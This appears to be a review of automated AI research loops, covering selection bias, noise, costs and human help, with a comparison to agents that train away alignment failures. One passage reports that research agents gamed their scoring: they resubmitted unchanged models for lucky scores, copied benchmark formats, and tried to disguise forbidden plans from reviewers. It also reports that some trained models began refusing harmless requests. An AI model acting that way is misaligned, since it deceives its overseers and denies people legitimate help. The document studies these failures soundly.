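Noise also affected Google DeepMind's search for probes, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attribute the "climbing randomness" early in the run to the seeds that set a probe's random starting weights, since an architecture could score higher by drawing a good seed. To reduce the noise, they trained each architecture from several seeds. They also simulated a simplified search, with random true improvements and random measurement errors, to decide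 whether to spend more compute on reducing noise.

Their seed data shows how much a lucky seed can lower test error. For two of the best designs, the run with the lowest validation error out of 100 had a test error of 2.5%. Picking by test error instead would have given 1.9% for one and 1.7% for the other. These differences are several times the gap between AlphaEvolve's final probe and the hand-designed rolling-means probe. A good seed can benefit whoever deploys that probe, but it isn't evidence that the architecture is better.

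### How well the calculation predicts real bias

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured selection bias in GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to a language model. On each of two text-classification tasks, GEPA scored its candidates on either 16 or 256 validation items, with the same limit on model calls. With 16 items, it could score many more candidates. In the table, the false gain is the apparent gain minus the gain on held-out data. The last column uses the formula for $n$ equal variants, with $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$ as the noise in an accuracy $p$ measured on $k$ items.

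| Task | Validation items | Candidates | Apparent gain | Held-out gain | False gain | Predicted false gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 114 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 | 29 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 80 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 20.9 | 29 |
| TREC | 256 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4 |

The formula's estimates are about the right size but too high every time. One reason is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much luck can raise a candidate's score when the starting point is already 64% to 70%. The held-out gains did not differ significantly between scoring on 16 items and scoring on 256. On a fixed budget, scoring each candidate more precisely means testing fewer candidates, so here it made the reported gain much more accurate without clearly improving the result.

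Another reason for the overestimate is that candidates share some of their noise. For AutoML systems that choose among many trained models, *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the one that validation data would have picked. At the largest budget, the difference was 0.27 points, while a standard upper bound for independent noise, $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$, gave 1.30. All the candidates had the same test rows. If those rows happen to be hard, every score falls and the ranking stays the same, so only the noise that candidates don't share inflates the winner's score.

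In the Pando search, much of the luck of which planted rules the test set contains is shared in this way and cancels out, but GPT's randomness differs from run to run and doesn't. The calculation for independent noise therefore estimates the bias from rerun noise reasonably well, but it would overstate the bias if $s$ also included differences in difficulty between models.

### Whether a mostly noisy search is still worthwhile

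One of the probe paper's authors raised the same concern in a comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. The commenter worried that Karpathy's example would lead people to optimise directly on their evaluations, and suspected that many claimed gains from automated research are noise, since AIs can try far more ideas than humans. They pointed out that the last improvement in a run Karpathy had posted was a change of random seed.

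Chanin largely agreed but argued that a search is worth running even if 90% of what it finds is noise, as long as the other 10% is insightful or the search leads to new ideas. He also advised against assuming, without proper validation, that the changes would help on real language models.

The two positions are compatible if the search's output is a list of ideas to test. That list is less useful if finding the real improvements in it is expensive. A test on synthetic data is quick, but Chanin estimated that properly evaluating one change on a language model could easily cost more than $1,000. If one change in ten is real, finding it would cost around $10,000, which considerably weakens the case for a cheap search. Someone who adopts the winning design without testing its changes also adopts the ones that scored well only by chance.

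The comment also combines noise and tuning to a single model, which need different remedies. Noise probably explains little of Chanin's gain in F1, but some of that gain may come from tuning to one synthetic model. That part would reappear in every rerun of the test and could still vanish on another model.

### Scoring again and keeping a test untouched

The most direct way to reduce noise is to score each variant several times. Averaging $k$ independent scores divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it from 3 points to 0.5 takes 36 runs per variant.

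*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows that a search's winners can look better than they are when scored with too few repeats. The paper compared automated searches for "scaffolds", fixed sequences of language-model calls that solve competition maths problems. The searches scored each scaffold on about 100 questions, including repeats. The winners' validation accuracy fell when the researchers rescored them ten times instead of three. On a test from the following year, their accuracy was more than 10% lower than in validation, compared with about 5% lower for a simple majority vote, which asks the same model several times and takes the most common answer. The majority vote beat every scaffold the searches found.

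Reducing the standard deviation to half a point would have required more than 60 runs per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every candidate roughly and then rescores the top fifth more carefully. They estimate that this costs half as much as scoring every candidate carefully. The cascade, combined with a selection rule that compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages, found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

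Detecting that a variant merely suits the development data requires an untouched test set, because scoring the variant repeatedly on the development data cannot show this. Ideally, the agent has no access to the test set. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the test data is outside the agent's computing environment, and a human operator runs the final evaluation after the search ends.

The interpretability searches came close to this standard. Claude Code's two runs on Pando's 66-model holdout set add little bias if the first did not guide the search. In the probe search, the feedback to AlphaEvolve included some long-prompt data that the main comparison otherwise reserved for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues don't think this contaminated their results much, because the final architecture also did well on a different model with different data. But the architecture only tied with the attention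 probe there, so that result doesn't rule out some tuning to the long prompts.

A held-out test set removes selection bias, but its scores are still noisy. Accuracy varies between Pando models with a standard deviation of about 20 points, mostly because some rules are much harder than others. A 90% interval based on 66 models would therefore extend about 4 points either side of the mean accuracy, twice the final agent's 2-point lead over RelP.

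### Comparing methods on the same models

Comparing methods on the same models can make such a test far more precise. Zhong and colleagues describe most of the accuracy gains as within the overlap of the intervals, but overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equal. On car-purchase models, the final agent scored 82.7 ± 3.3% and RelP scored 80.7 ± 3.7%. Intervals this wide would overlap until the gap reached 7.0 points. Even if the methods had run on separate sets of models, the uncertainty in their difference would be only $\sqrt{3.3^2+3.7^2}$, or about 5.0 points, so a 6-point lead would be statistically clear.

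The methods presumably ran on the same 80 models, which reduces the uncertainty further. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' accuracies across models, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for the 2-point gain is ±3.5 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the interval is ±1.6 points. The gain is distinguishable from zero only if the correlation exceeds about 0.84. The correlation is probably at least 0.5, because the published averages suggest that rule depth alone explains about half of the variation in RelP's accuracy, and both methods are less accurate on deep rules. Whether it reaches 0.84 is unclear without the results for each model. Zhong and colleagues say they will release ten versions of the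 agent, from the first to the last, which would let others run the paired comparison.

Pairing does not correct for selection, however. If Claude Code chose the final agent partly by its scores on those same models, a paired test would measure the inflated gain more precisely.

Kramár and colleagues resample training runs when comparing probes, which accounts for selection among seeds but not for AlphaEvolve's selection among 2,500 architectures. For the latter, they still rely on the separate test sets.

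### Independent searches and random sampling

A single search can succeed or fail by chance, and only further searches can show whether it did. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) averages ten runs of each search method and compares their 50 best programs, so that one lucky program cannot decide the result. In interpretability, the closest equivalent is Bussmann's separate search for better SAEs, which also raised F1 but found a different method. This makes Chanin's success less likely to be a fluke, but both searches used the same synthetic benchmark, so both results could depend on its quirks.

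Even a repeatable gain may not come from the loop, because a language model asked for 78 independent ideas would probably produce some good ones without seeing any scores. The right control is therefore to sample the same number of candidates independently from the same model, score them the same way and keep the best.

Gideoni and colleagues ran this control against more complicated code-evolution systems, using two baselines. Independent sampling draws each program separately. The sequential baseline shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four, and the sequential baseline did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. In ten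 machine-learning competitions, the sequential baseline beat a specialised system on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. Building on earlier programs seems to have helped in the competitions, even though those programs weren't chosen for their scores.

When Kramár and colleagues automated attacks on a model's safeguards, they similarly found that repeating the first attempt worked better than letting the attacker adapt over several turns.

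Feedback helps in some searches. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for managing mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Evolution kept improving as the number of proposals grew, whereas prompting alone gained little after the first few. These scores come from the same data used to choose the winners, but both methods had the same number of chances at a lucky score, so selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

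The table shows which remedies the three interpretability searches reported.

| Remedy | Pando agent | Probes | SAE designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | Several rounds on 40 models, later in the search | Several seeds per architecture | Not reported |
| Untouched test | 66 models, run twice, scores not published | Separate test sets, but the search saw some long-prompt data | No second synthetic model |
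| Comparison allowing for shared noise or selection | Separate intervals only | Resampling of 100 seeds | Not reported |
| Independent searches | One | One large run | Two, by different researchers |
| Random sampling at equal budget | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Singh and colleagues also finished their search for readable regression models with new tests and datasets, and they ran more than one search. Haklay and colleagues repeated their circuit analyses, and Tan and colleagues averaged three runs of each agent. In those last two studies, the repeats were needed more for precision than for correcting selection bias, because neither study involved picking a winner from dozens of variants.

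The clearest gap is the lack of a comparison with random sampling, and Pando would be a good place to run one. Claude Code could write 78 versions of the starting agent without seeing any scores. The researchers would score them on the calibration set, rescore the best few and test the winner on new models alongside the agent from the original search. If the two agents did equally well, that would suggest the original gain came more from ideas Claude already had than from 25 hours of feedback.

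## Compute, money, time and human help

The interpretability loops with reported costs were fairly cheap. The Pando search cost about $600, and repeating most of the search for regression models would cost about $300. But checking what a loop found can cost more than the search, and none of these figures includes the hours people spent helping.

In the table, "not reported" means that the researchers give no figure, and a dash means only that the table gives none.

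| Loop | Time | Trials | Hardware | Spending on models | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pando agent | 25.5 hours | 78 versions | — | About $600 in API credits | 22 inputs |
| SAE designs | A night and a further day | Not reported; about 20 minutes each | One GPU per trial | Flat-rate subscription; usage not reported | Edits to the task file; number not reported |
| Probes | — | About 2,500 architectures | TPUs (Google's AI chips) | — | Usually a review between a small search and a larger one |
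| Regression models | Not reported | 716 models in ten runs | Not reported | About $300 in subscriptions for the Claude runs; the rest not priced | Automatic prompts to continue |
| Circuit agent | — | 6,382 tool calls | — | — | Circuit and 20 prompts supplied in advance |
| InterpAgent | — | Up to four revisions per feature | — | 13 model calls per feature | — |
| DAFI | — | Up to ten rounds per feature | — | — | — |
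| SAEScientist-Bench agents | Up to an hour per task | No limit within the hour | — | — | — |

The Pando search averaged roughly $8 and 20 minutes per version, but both figures varied widely. A run on the quick set needs 4 calls to GPT-5.1 to write rules and 360 calls to GPT-4.1 to apply them. A calibration run needs ten times as many. The $600 presumably also excludes the cost of building the benchmark, for which Zhong and colleagues had trained 720 models on 100,000 examples each.

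Chanin couldn't say what his agent's tokens would have cost without a subscription, but he thought the agent used few because it spent most of its time waiting for the GPU. A single GPU running non-stop for two days could have trained at most about 144 SAEs.

Singh and colleagues give the most detailed account of token use. Across their ten runs, the agents read or wrote 69 million new tokens and reread 2.8 billion tokens from earlier parts of the conversation. A reread token costs about a tenth as much as a new input token, so the rereading cost as much as about 285 million new input tokens. The language models that graded readability used a further 44.5 million tokens over 38,099 calls.

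Using more tokens didn't clearly produce better regression models. One Claude run used about 10,000 fresh tokens per model it tried, and one Codex run used about 645,000. But results varied as much between repeated runs of the same agent as between different agents and effort levels.

The circuit agent used tool calls to run three analyses of each of 143 components. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component, compared with one for the single pass, so it used several times as many model responses without consistently improving the results.

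### Why checking can cost more than searching

A search only has to rank candidates on a small, fast test, but confirming an improvement requires measuring it precisely, often on more data or a more realistic model. Chanin's agent could test an idea on synthetic data in 20 minutes. He estimated that properly testing one change on real language models could easily cost $1,000 or more.

Because SAEBench scores are noisy and can change with the number of active latents, a proper test requires training both the old and the new design at several sparsity levels, with several random seeds at each. Even three seeds at three levels would require 18 SAEs. Chanin estimated that testing all five of his changes separately would cost at least $5,000, which is more than eight times the price of the Pando search. Bussmann expected his leave-one-out refinement to be much cheaper to test because it works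 on SAEs that are already trained.

On Pando, the final agent's published scores cover 480 models, the same number that 12 calibration runs or 120 quick runs would cover. API costs also limited the main benchmark, where Zhong and colleagues tested their additional tool variants on only two of the three scenarios.

Checking whether the new regression models were useful also took a lot of work. Singh and colleagues had four agents analyse 13 datasets under four prompts, three times each, for a total of 624 complete analyses. GPT-4o graded each analysis three times.

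Kramár and colleagues needed 22 times as much compute to train probes on long prompts as on short ones. Long prompts' activations don't fit in a TPU's memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out. If every trial had trained on long prompts, 2,500 architectures would have needed as much compute as 55,000 on short ones. The final comparison was more thorough than the search, with 100 training runs per design.

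However, some of the missing checks would have taken little compute. Neither search has published a test that removes each change in turn, and the compute and time needed don't explain why. Chanin could have trained his final SAE and five versions of it, each with one change removed, using five seeds each. At 20 minutes per SAE, that is ten GPU-hours. The final Pando agent keeps six substantive changes, and removing each in turn would take six calibration runs, or about three and a half hours.

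### What the found methods cost to run

The gradient baseline on Pando needs one backward pass through a 2B model for each of the ten labelled inputs. RelP needs the same number, with modified rules. The agent that the search found also makes these ten passes, then has the model write up to ten tokens of explanation per input. The starting agent allowed 20 tokens, so the search halved that part of the compute.

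The found agent also sends GPT-5.1 longer instructions, the model's stated reasons and the candidate rules. But some of its evidence is shorter, because it lists only four fields per input, while the RelP baseline lists a score for every token. So the prompt may not be much longer overall, although the instruction to check every example could make GPT-5.1 reason for longer. Both methods then make the same 90 calls to GPT-4.1. The extra running cost is probably small, especially compared with circuit tracing, which gave GPT-5.1 about 200,000 tokens per model and didn't help.

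The LISTA encoder could nearly double an SAE's computation. An ordinary SAE encodes and decodes each input once, and LISTA's refinement step adds a second encoding and decoding. The extra computation would matter to anyone running an SAE over billions of tokens.

Kramár and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's probe and their hand-designed rolling-means probe cost almost the same to run, and that both are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model classifier. They also tested a simple hand-designed combination that runs the rolling-means probe on every prompt and sends a prompt to a language model only when the probe's result is uncertain. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

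Singh and colleagues don't report how long their evolved regression models take to fit. Several of these models train more than one predictor. HingeEBM, for example, contains a hidden EBM that can take 1,000 rounds of training, so it must be slower to fit than ordinary least squares. The difference would be hard to see in the tests, which used at most 1,000 rows of each dataset. An agent may have less to read with the evolved models, because they often have a fixed limit on the length of their printed text, while the EBM's text grows with the data.

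### How much people helped

Zhong and colleagues list every human input to the Pando search, which makes it the best-documented case.

| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| Starting the session, logging in and configuring tools | 6 |
| Permission to edit library files | 1 |
| Starting or restarting the loop after it ran out of context | 4 |
| Reminders to record results | 3 |
| Confirming a bug fix | 1 |
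| Suggestions about research direction | 3 |
| Explaining that new or altered inputs were not allowed | 1 |
| Code changes pushed by a person | 3 |

The researchers seem to mention confirming the same bug fix under two categories, so the exact counts of human inputs matter less than what the inputs did. Most were routine, and a simple script could have handled some of them. In the search for regression models, for instance, the agent had instructions never to pause for a human, and if it stopped anyway, it automatically received the message "Continue."

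A few inputs mattered much more. One was permission to edit library files, which Claude Code used to add RelP and rewrite GPT-5.1's instructions. At least three of the changes it kept depended on this.

The most important suggestion came after 3 hours and 44 minutes, when Claude Code had run 21 experiments and had gone nearly three hours without a notable improvement. A researcher noticed that it was stuck and told it to "try more radical approaches". Without further hints, Claude Code then came up with the candidate rules, the first change to beat RelP on the calibration set.

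Around the same time, a person noticed that the GPUs were mostly idle and rewrote the evaluation code to run jobs in parallel, which made evaluation five times faster from experiment 22 onward. The remaining 57 experiments took almost 22 hours. If evaluation accounted for all of that time, the same experiments would have taken about four and a half days with the old code. The faster code and the push for bolder ideas took effect at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the later progress.

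Zhong and colleagues encouraged Claude Code to try the backward lens, an idea it had considered and given low priority. The test failed, so the suggestion took time without raising the score. Their statement that people gave no method-specific guidance is therefore true of the changes Claude Code kept, but not of the whole search.

Chanin influenced what his agent tried, while the people running the Pando search mostly influenced how bold and how fast that search was. As his agent worked, he edited a list of ideas in its task file, and the agent read the new version at the start of its next sprint. Two of the five changes in the final SAE were on his list or came from him. He also told the agent to look at related fields before starting, which probably helped it find the LISTA paper.

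Singh and colleagues intervened least during their runs, but they still decided when to stop and chose the ten models for the final package. They also had to inspect models by hand afterwards to find those that had copied test answers into their printed text, so less supervision during a search can mean more work later.

### What a cost per point can show

The Pando search's cost per point of improvement depends mostly on the choice of baseline and models. On car-purchase models, its final agent scored 2.0 points higher than RelP, which works out to $300 per point. On models with misleading explanations, the agent's lead over RelP was 0.8 points, which works out to $750 per point. Compared with the starting agent on the calibration set, the final agent improved accuracy from 78.0% to 83.4%, at about $110 per point.

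The cost per point is also very uncertain. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' scores, the 90% interval for the 2.0-point gain implies a cost of about $170 to $1,500 per point. With a correlation of 0.5, the cost per point has no upper limit, because the gain could be zero.

The gains also slowed quickly, which an average doesn't show. Switching to RelP took five minutes and added 0.8 points, at a cost of about $2 based on the search's average rate of spending. The next 0.7 points took another 47 minutes, and the remaining 3.9 or so took more than 24 hours.

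Comparing GPU-hours per point makes little sense when searches use different benchmarks. Chanin's search gained nine points of F1 in at most about 48 hours on one GPU, or roughly five GPU-hours per point. But those points measure how well an SAE recovers synthetic features, and nobody knows how many points the same changes would add on a real language model. GPU-hours per point are more useful for comparing two searches on the same benchmark, or for deciding when to stop one.

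None of these studies gave a person the same task and budget as the agent, so they can't show whether an agent is cheaper than a person. Someone who knew Pando's code could have switched to RelP in minutes, and Chanin thought LISTA would be obvious to the right expert. A person would also have to be paid, and might lose focus while waiting for results. Chanin found it hard to concentrate when he had to check an experiment every hour, whereas his agent started the next one. A direct comparison would give an experienced researcher the starting agent, the same $600 and 25.5 hours of working time, and test both final agents on new models. It would also need to count the hours people spent helping Claude Code.

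## Comparison with automated research on alignment training and open-ended questions

The searches for a better Pando agent and for better probes barely beat the best hand-designed methods. Either the agents are weak researchers, or these tasks have little room for improvement. Research loops on other problems offer some evidence about which. Claude Opus 4.8 did well at finding ways to train bad behaviour out of models and badly at answering open research questions, so performance depends heavily on the task. But the studies also differ in their tools, budgets and grading, so any explanation of the gap is an inference made without a controlled comparison.

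### Training away ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output). For each behaviour, five Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (a data-centre GPU), and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and code, but could not see test questions or train on a stronger model's answers.

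The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark $b$:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark.

The best score rose for all ten failures, though by very different amounts, reaching 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark held out from the agents. The researchers then chose among the leading methods by held-out score and tested the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted.

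The cleanest test was Petri, an auditing tool that nobody had used to select these methods. In Petri, one language model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. On both failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. The improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore seems to have added little outside the benchmarks, although Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure.

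The methods also lowered instruction-following scores on all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The general capability check missed these drops because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

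### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The setup of the comparison heavily favours the agents. The human researchers could not run their ideas, see a score or revise anything, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One round of feedback might have fixed some of those ideas.

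The agents' advantage probably came more from repeated attempts than from better starting ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. When the researchers started 30 new searches from the human ideas, the final results were about as good as those from 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction.

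A monitor scanned all 1,601 agent transcripts for cheating, and a closer review confirmed it in 39 (2.4%), though this count excludes any cheating the monitor missed. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting selection bias. Ten transcripts involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer; some transcripts fell into more than one category. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none became the reported method.

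Other loops with automatic scores have also done well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that their agent reduced safety failures more than non-adaptive baselines did.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about personas and one about TabPFN. The team chose unpublished papers so that an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and additional credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

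The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They left more than half of the API budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

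AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing them. Unlike a benchmark score, a critical review doesn't show whether the next version is better. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that its researchers are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating AI research. Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections entirely, though, because the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

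*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a related result from a larger sample. In 456 attempts based on 152 conference papers, agents often did not reach the human authors' key decisions. This is weaker evidence of poor research, because a different decision can also be good.

### More compute did not help

A shortage of compute may not explain such failures. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, and none met the standard of a leading conference. The researchers then reran one agent, Codex, on the eight topics that need GPUs, giving it H100s instead of a slower A6000. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

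They conclude that experimental design is the bottleneck. About half of the original papers had underpowered experiments, for example with a single small dataset or one random seed. Faster hardware does little for an agent that plans too few experiments, and a larger budget would not have helped the agents that left half of theirs unspent. But the hardware test covered only one agent, so it doesn't show that compute never matters.

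Interpretability was one of the 13 topics, and several of the papers were about SAEs. Claude Code's three interpretability papers averaged 4.44, compared with about 4.60 for all its papers, and Codex's three averaged 4.45, compared with 4.51. These scores give no sign that interpretability is unusually hard for agents among open-ended topics, though three papers per agent are too few to detect a small difference, and the reviewers were also agents.

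### Task features that may explain the gains

The table compares four features that could affect how much a loop improves on its baseline.

| Task | Automatic score | Room above the baseline | One trial | Can the agent change the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Three to five benchmarks | Large, above an untrained model | About 30 minutes of training | Yes, the training data |
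| Pando agent | Accuracy on planted rules | Limited, above RelP | 4 or 35 minutes | No |
| SAEs on synthetic data | Match to known features | Large, above a Matryoshka SAE | About 20 minutes | No |
| Probes for cyberattacks | Errors on labelled prompts | Limited, above the rolling-means probe | Not reported | No |
| SAEs on language models | Few reliable metrics | Unknown | $1,000 or more to test a change properly | Not tested |
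| Known circuits | Match to published roles, some of them wrong | Some, above a single pass | A few rounds of tool calls | Yes, the prompts |
| SAE feature explanations | Activation tests and language-model judges | Large, above a first draft | A round of test prompts | Yes, the prompts |
| Open research questions | None | Unknown | A whole experiment | Yes |

An automatic score is useful only if improving it also improves what it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues tested this by having a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. A larger test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) also found almost no transfer.

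The searches on Pando and synthetic SAEs each used a single benchmark, and the alignment gains failed to transfer when the search was set up that way. Pando's gains carried over to similar scenarios, but the synthetic SAE gains have not clearly carried over to language models. Running an SAE search on several synthetic models at once would bring it closer to the alignment setup.

Chen and colleagues chose models with a lot of room to improve. They required every benchmark's starting score to be between 0.05 and 0.9, and among the suitable models they took the one with the most room. They also measured gains from an untrained model, whereas the fairest baseline on Pando is RelP, which is already a good method.

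This difference accounts for much of the contrast. On Pando models without explanations, GPT-5.1 scores 75.0% with the examples alone, and the search's final agent averages 81.3% over the three scenarios. By the formula used for alignment training, this gain closes about 25% of the gap to a perfect score, close to the 26% for sycophancy. But RelP, a hand-designed method, closes 19% by itself, about three quarters of the search's gain. The comparison is rough because the sycophancy score is a geometric mean over several benchmarks and the gap on Pando includes points that no method could gain.

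A more direct test would be to remove RelP from Pando's code and repeat the search from the examples alone. If the agent found a method as good as RelP, the modest gain would probably be due to the strong baseline. If it didn't, the agent's limits would be the better explanation.

The synthetic SAE search fits the same pattern, since its starting design left plenty of room for improvement and the search produced a large gain. But room for improvement isn't enough if the agent can't measure its progress. In SAEScientist-Bench, for example, agents did worst on steering, the one stage they could not test.

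Trials on Pando and synthetic SAEs took about as long as those in alignment training, or less, so trial length doesn't explain Pando's smaller gain. It is a more serious obstacle for SAEs on real language models.

A large enough budget can overcome this obstacle. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight H100s and had them work on ten failures together. That comes to as much as 47 GPU-hours for each of the 341 submissions, about the same as Chanin's entire SAE search. The best score that passed every check rose from 11.2 in the first two hours to 21.6 on the last day. Higher scores came mostly from models that had started refusing harmless requests. The score was reliable only because the researchers had added a check for these refusals in advance.

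The alignment agents could build their own training data, and nearly all did, but in a test on sycophancy this freedom achieved little by itself. When limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, agents closed 4.5% of the gap with any data they liked and 6.0% with unaltered public datasets. Allowing one more training objective, which teaches the model to match a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7% under the same data rules. With no restrictions, agents closed 26.4% of the gap. Each figure comes from one search, and no search combined a free choice of objective with fixed data, so new data may still matter when the training method can exploit it.

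Changing the training data looked more effective in another experiment. Claude Sonnet 5, which could change only the data, brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

For probes, changing the data may help as much as changing the architecture, since an attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well as AlphaEvolve's best design. AlphaEvolve could change only the architecture, and the Pando search could not choose new inputs. But letting a search choose its own inputs doesn't guarantee a gain, because the circuit agent could write its own prompts and still didn't consistently beat a single pass.
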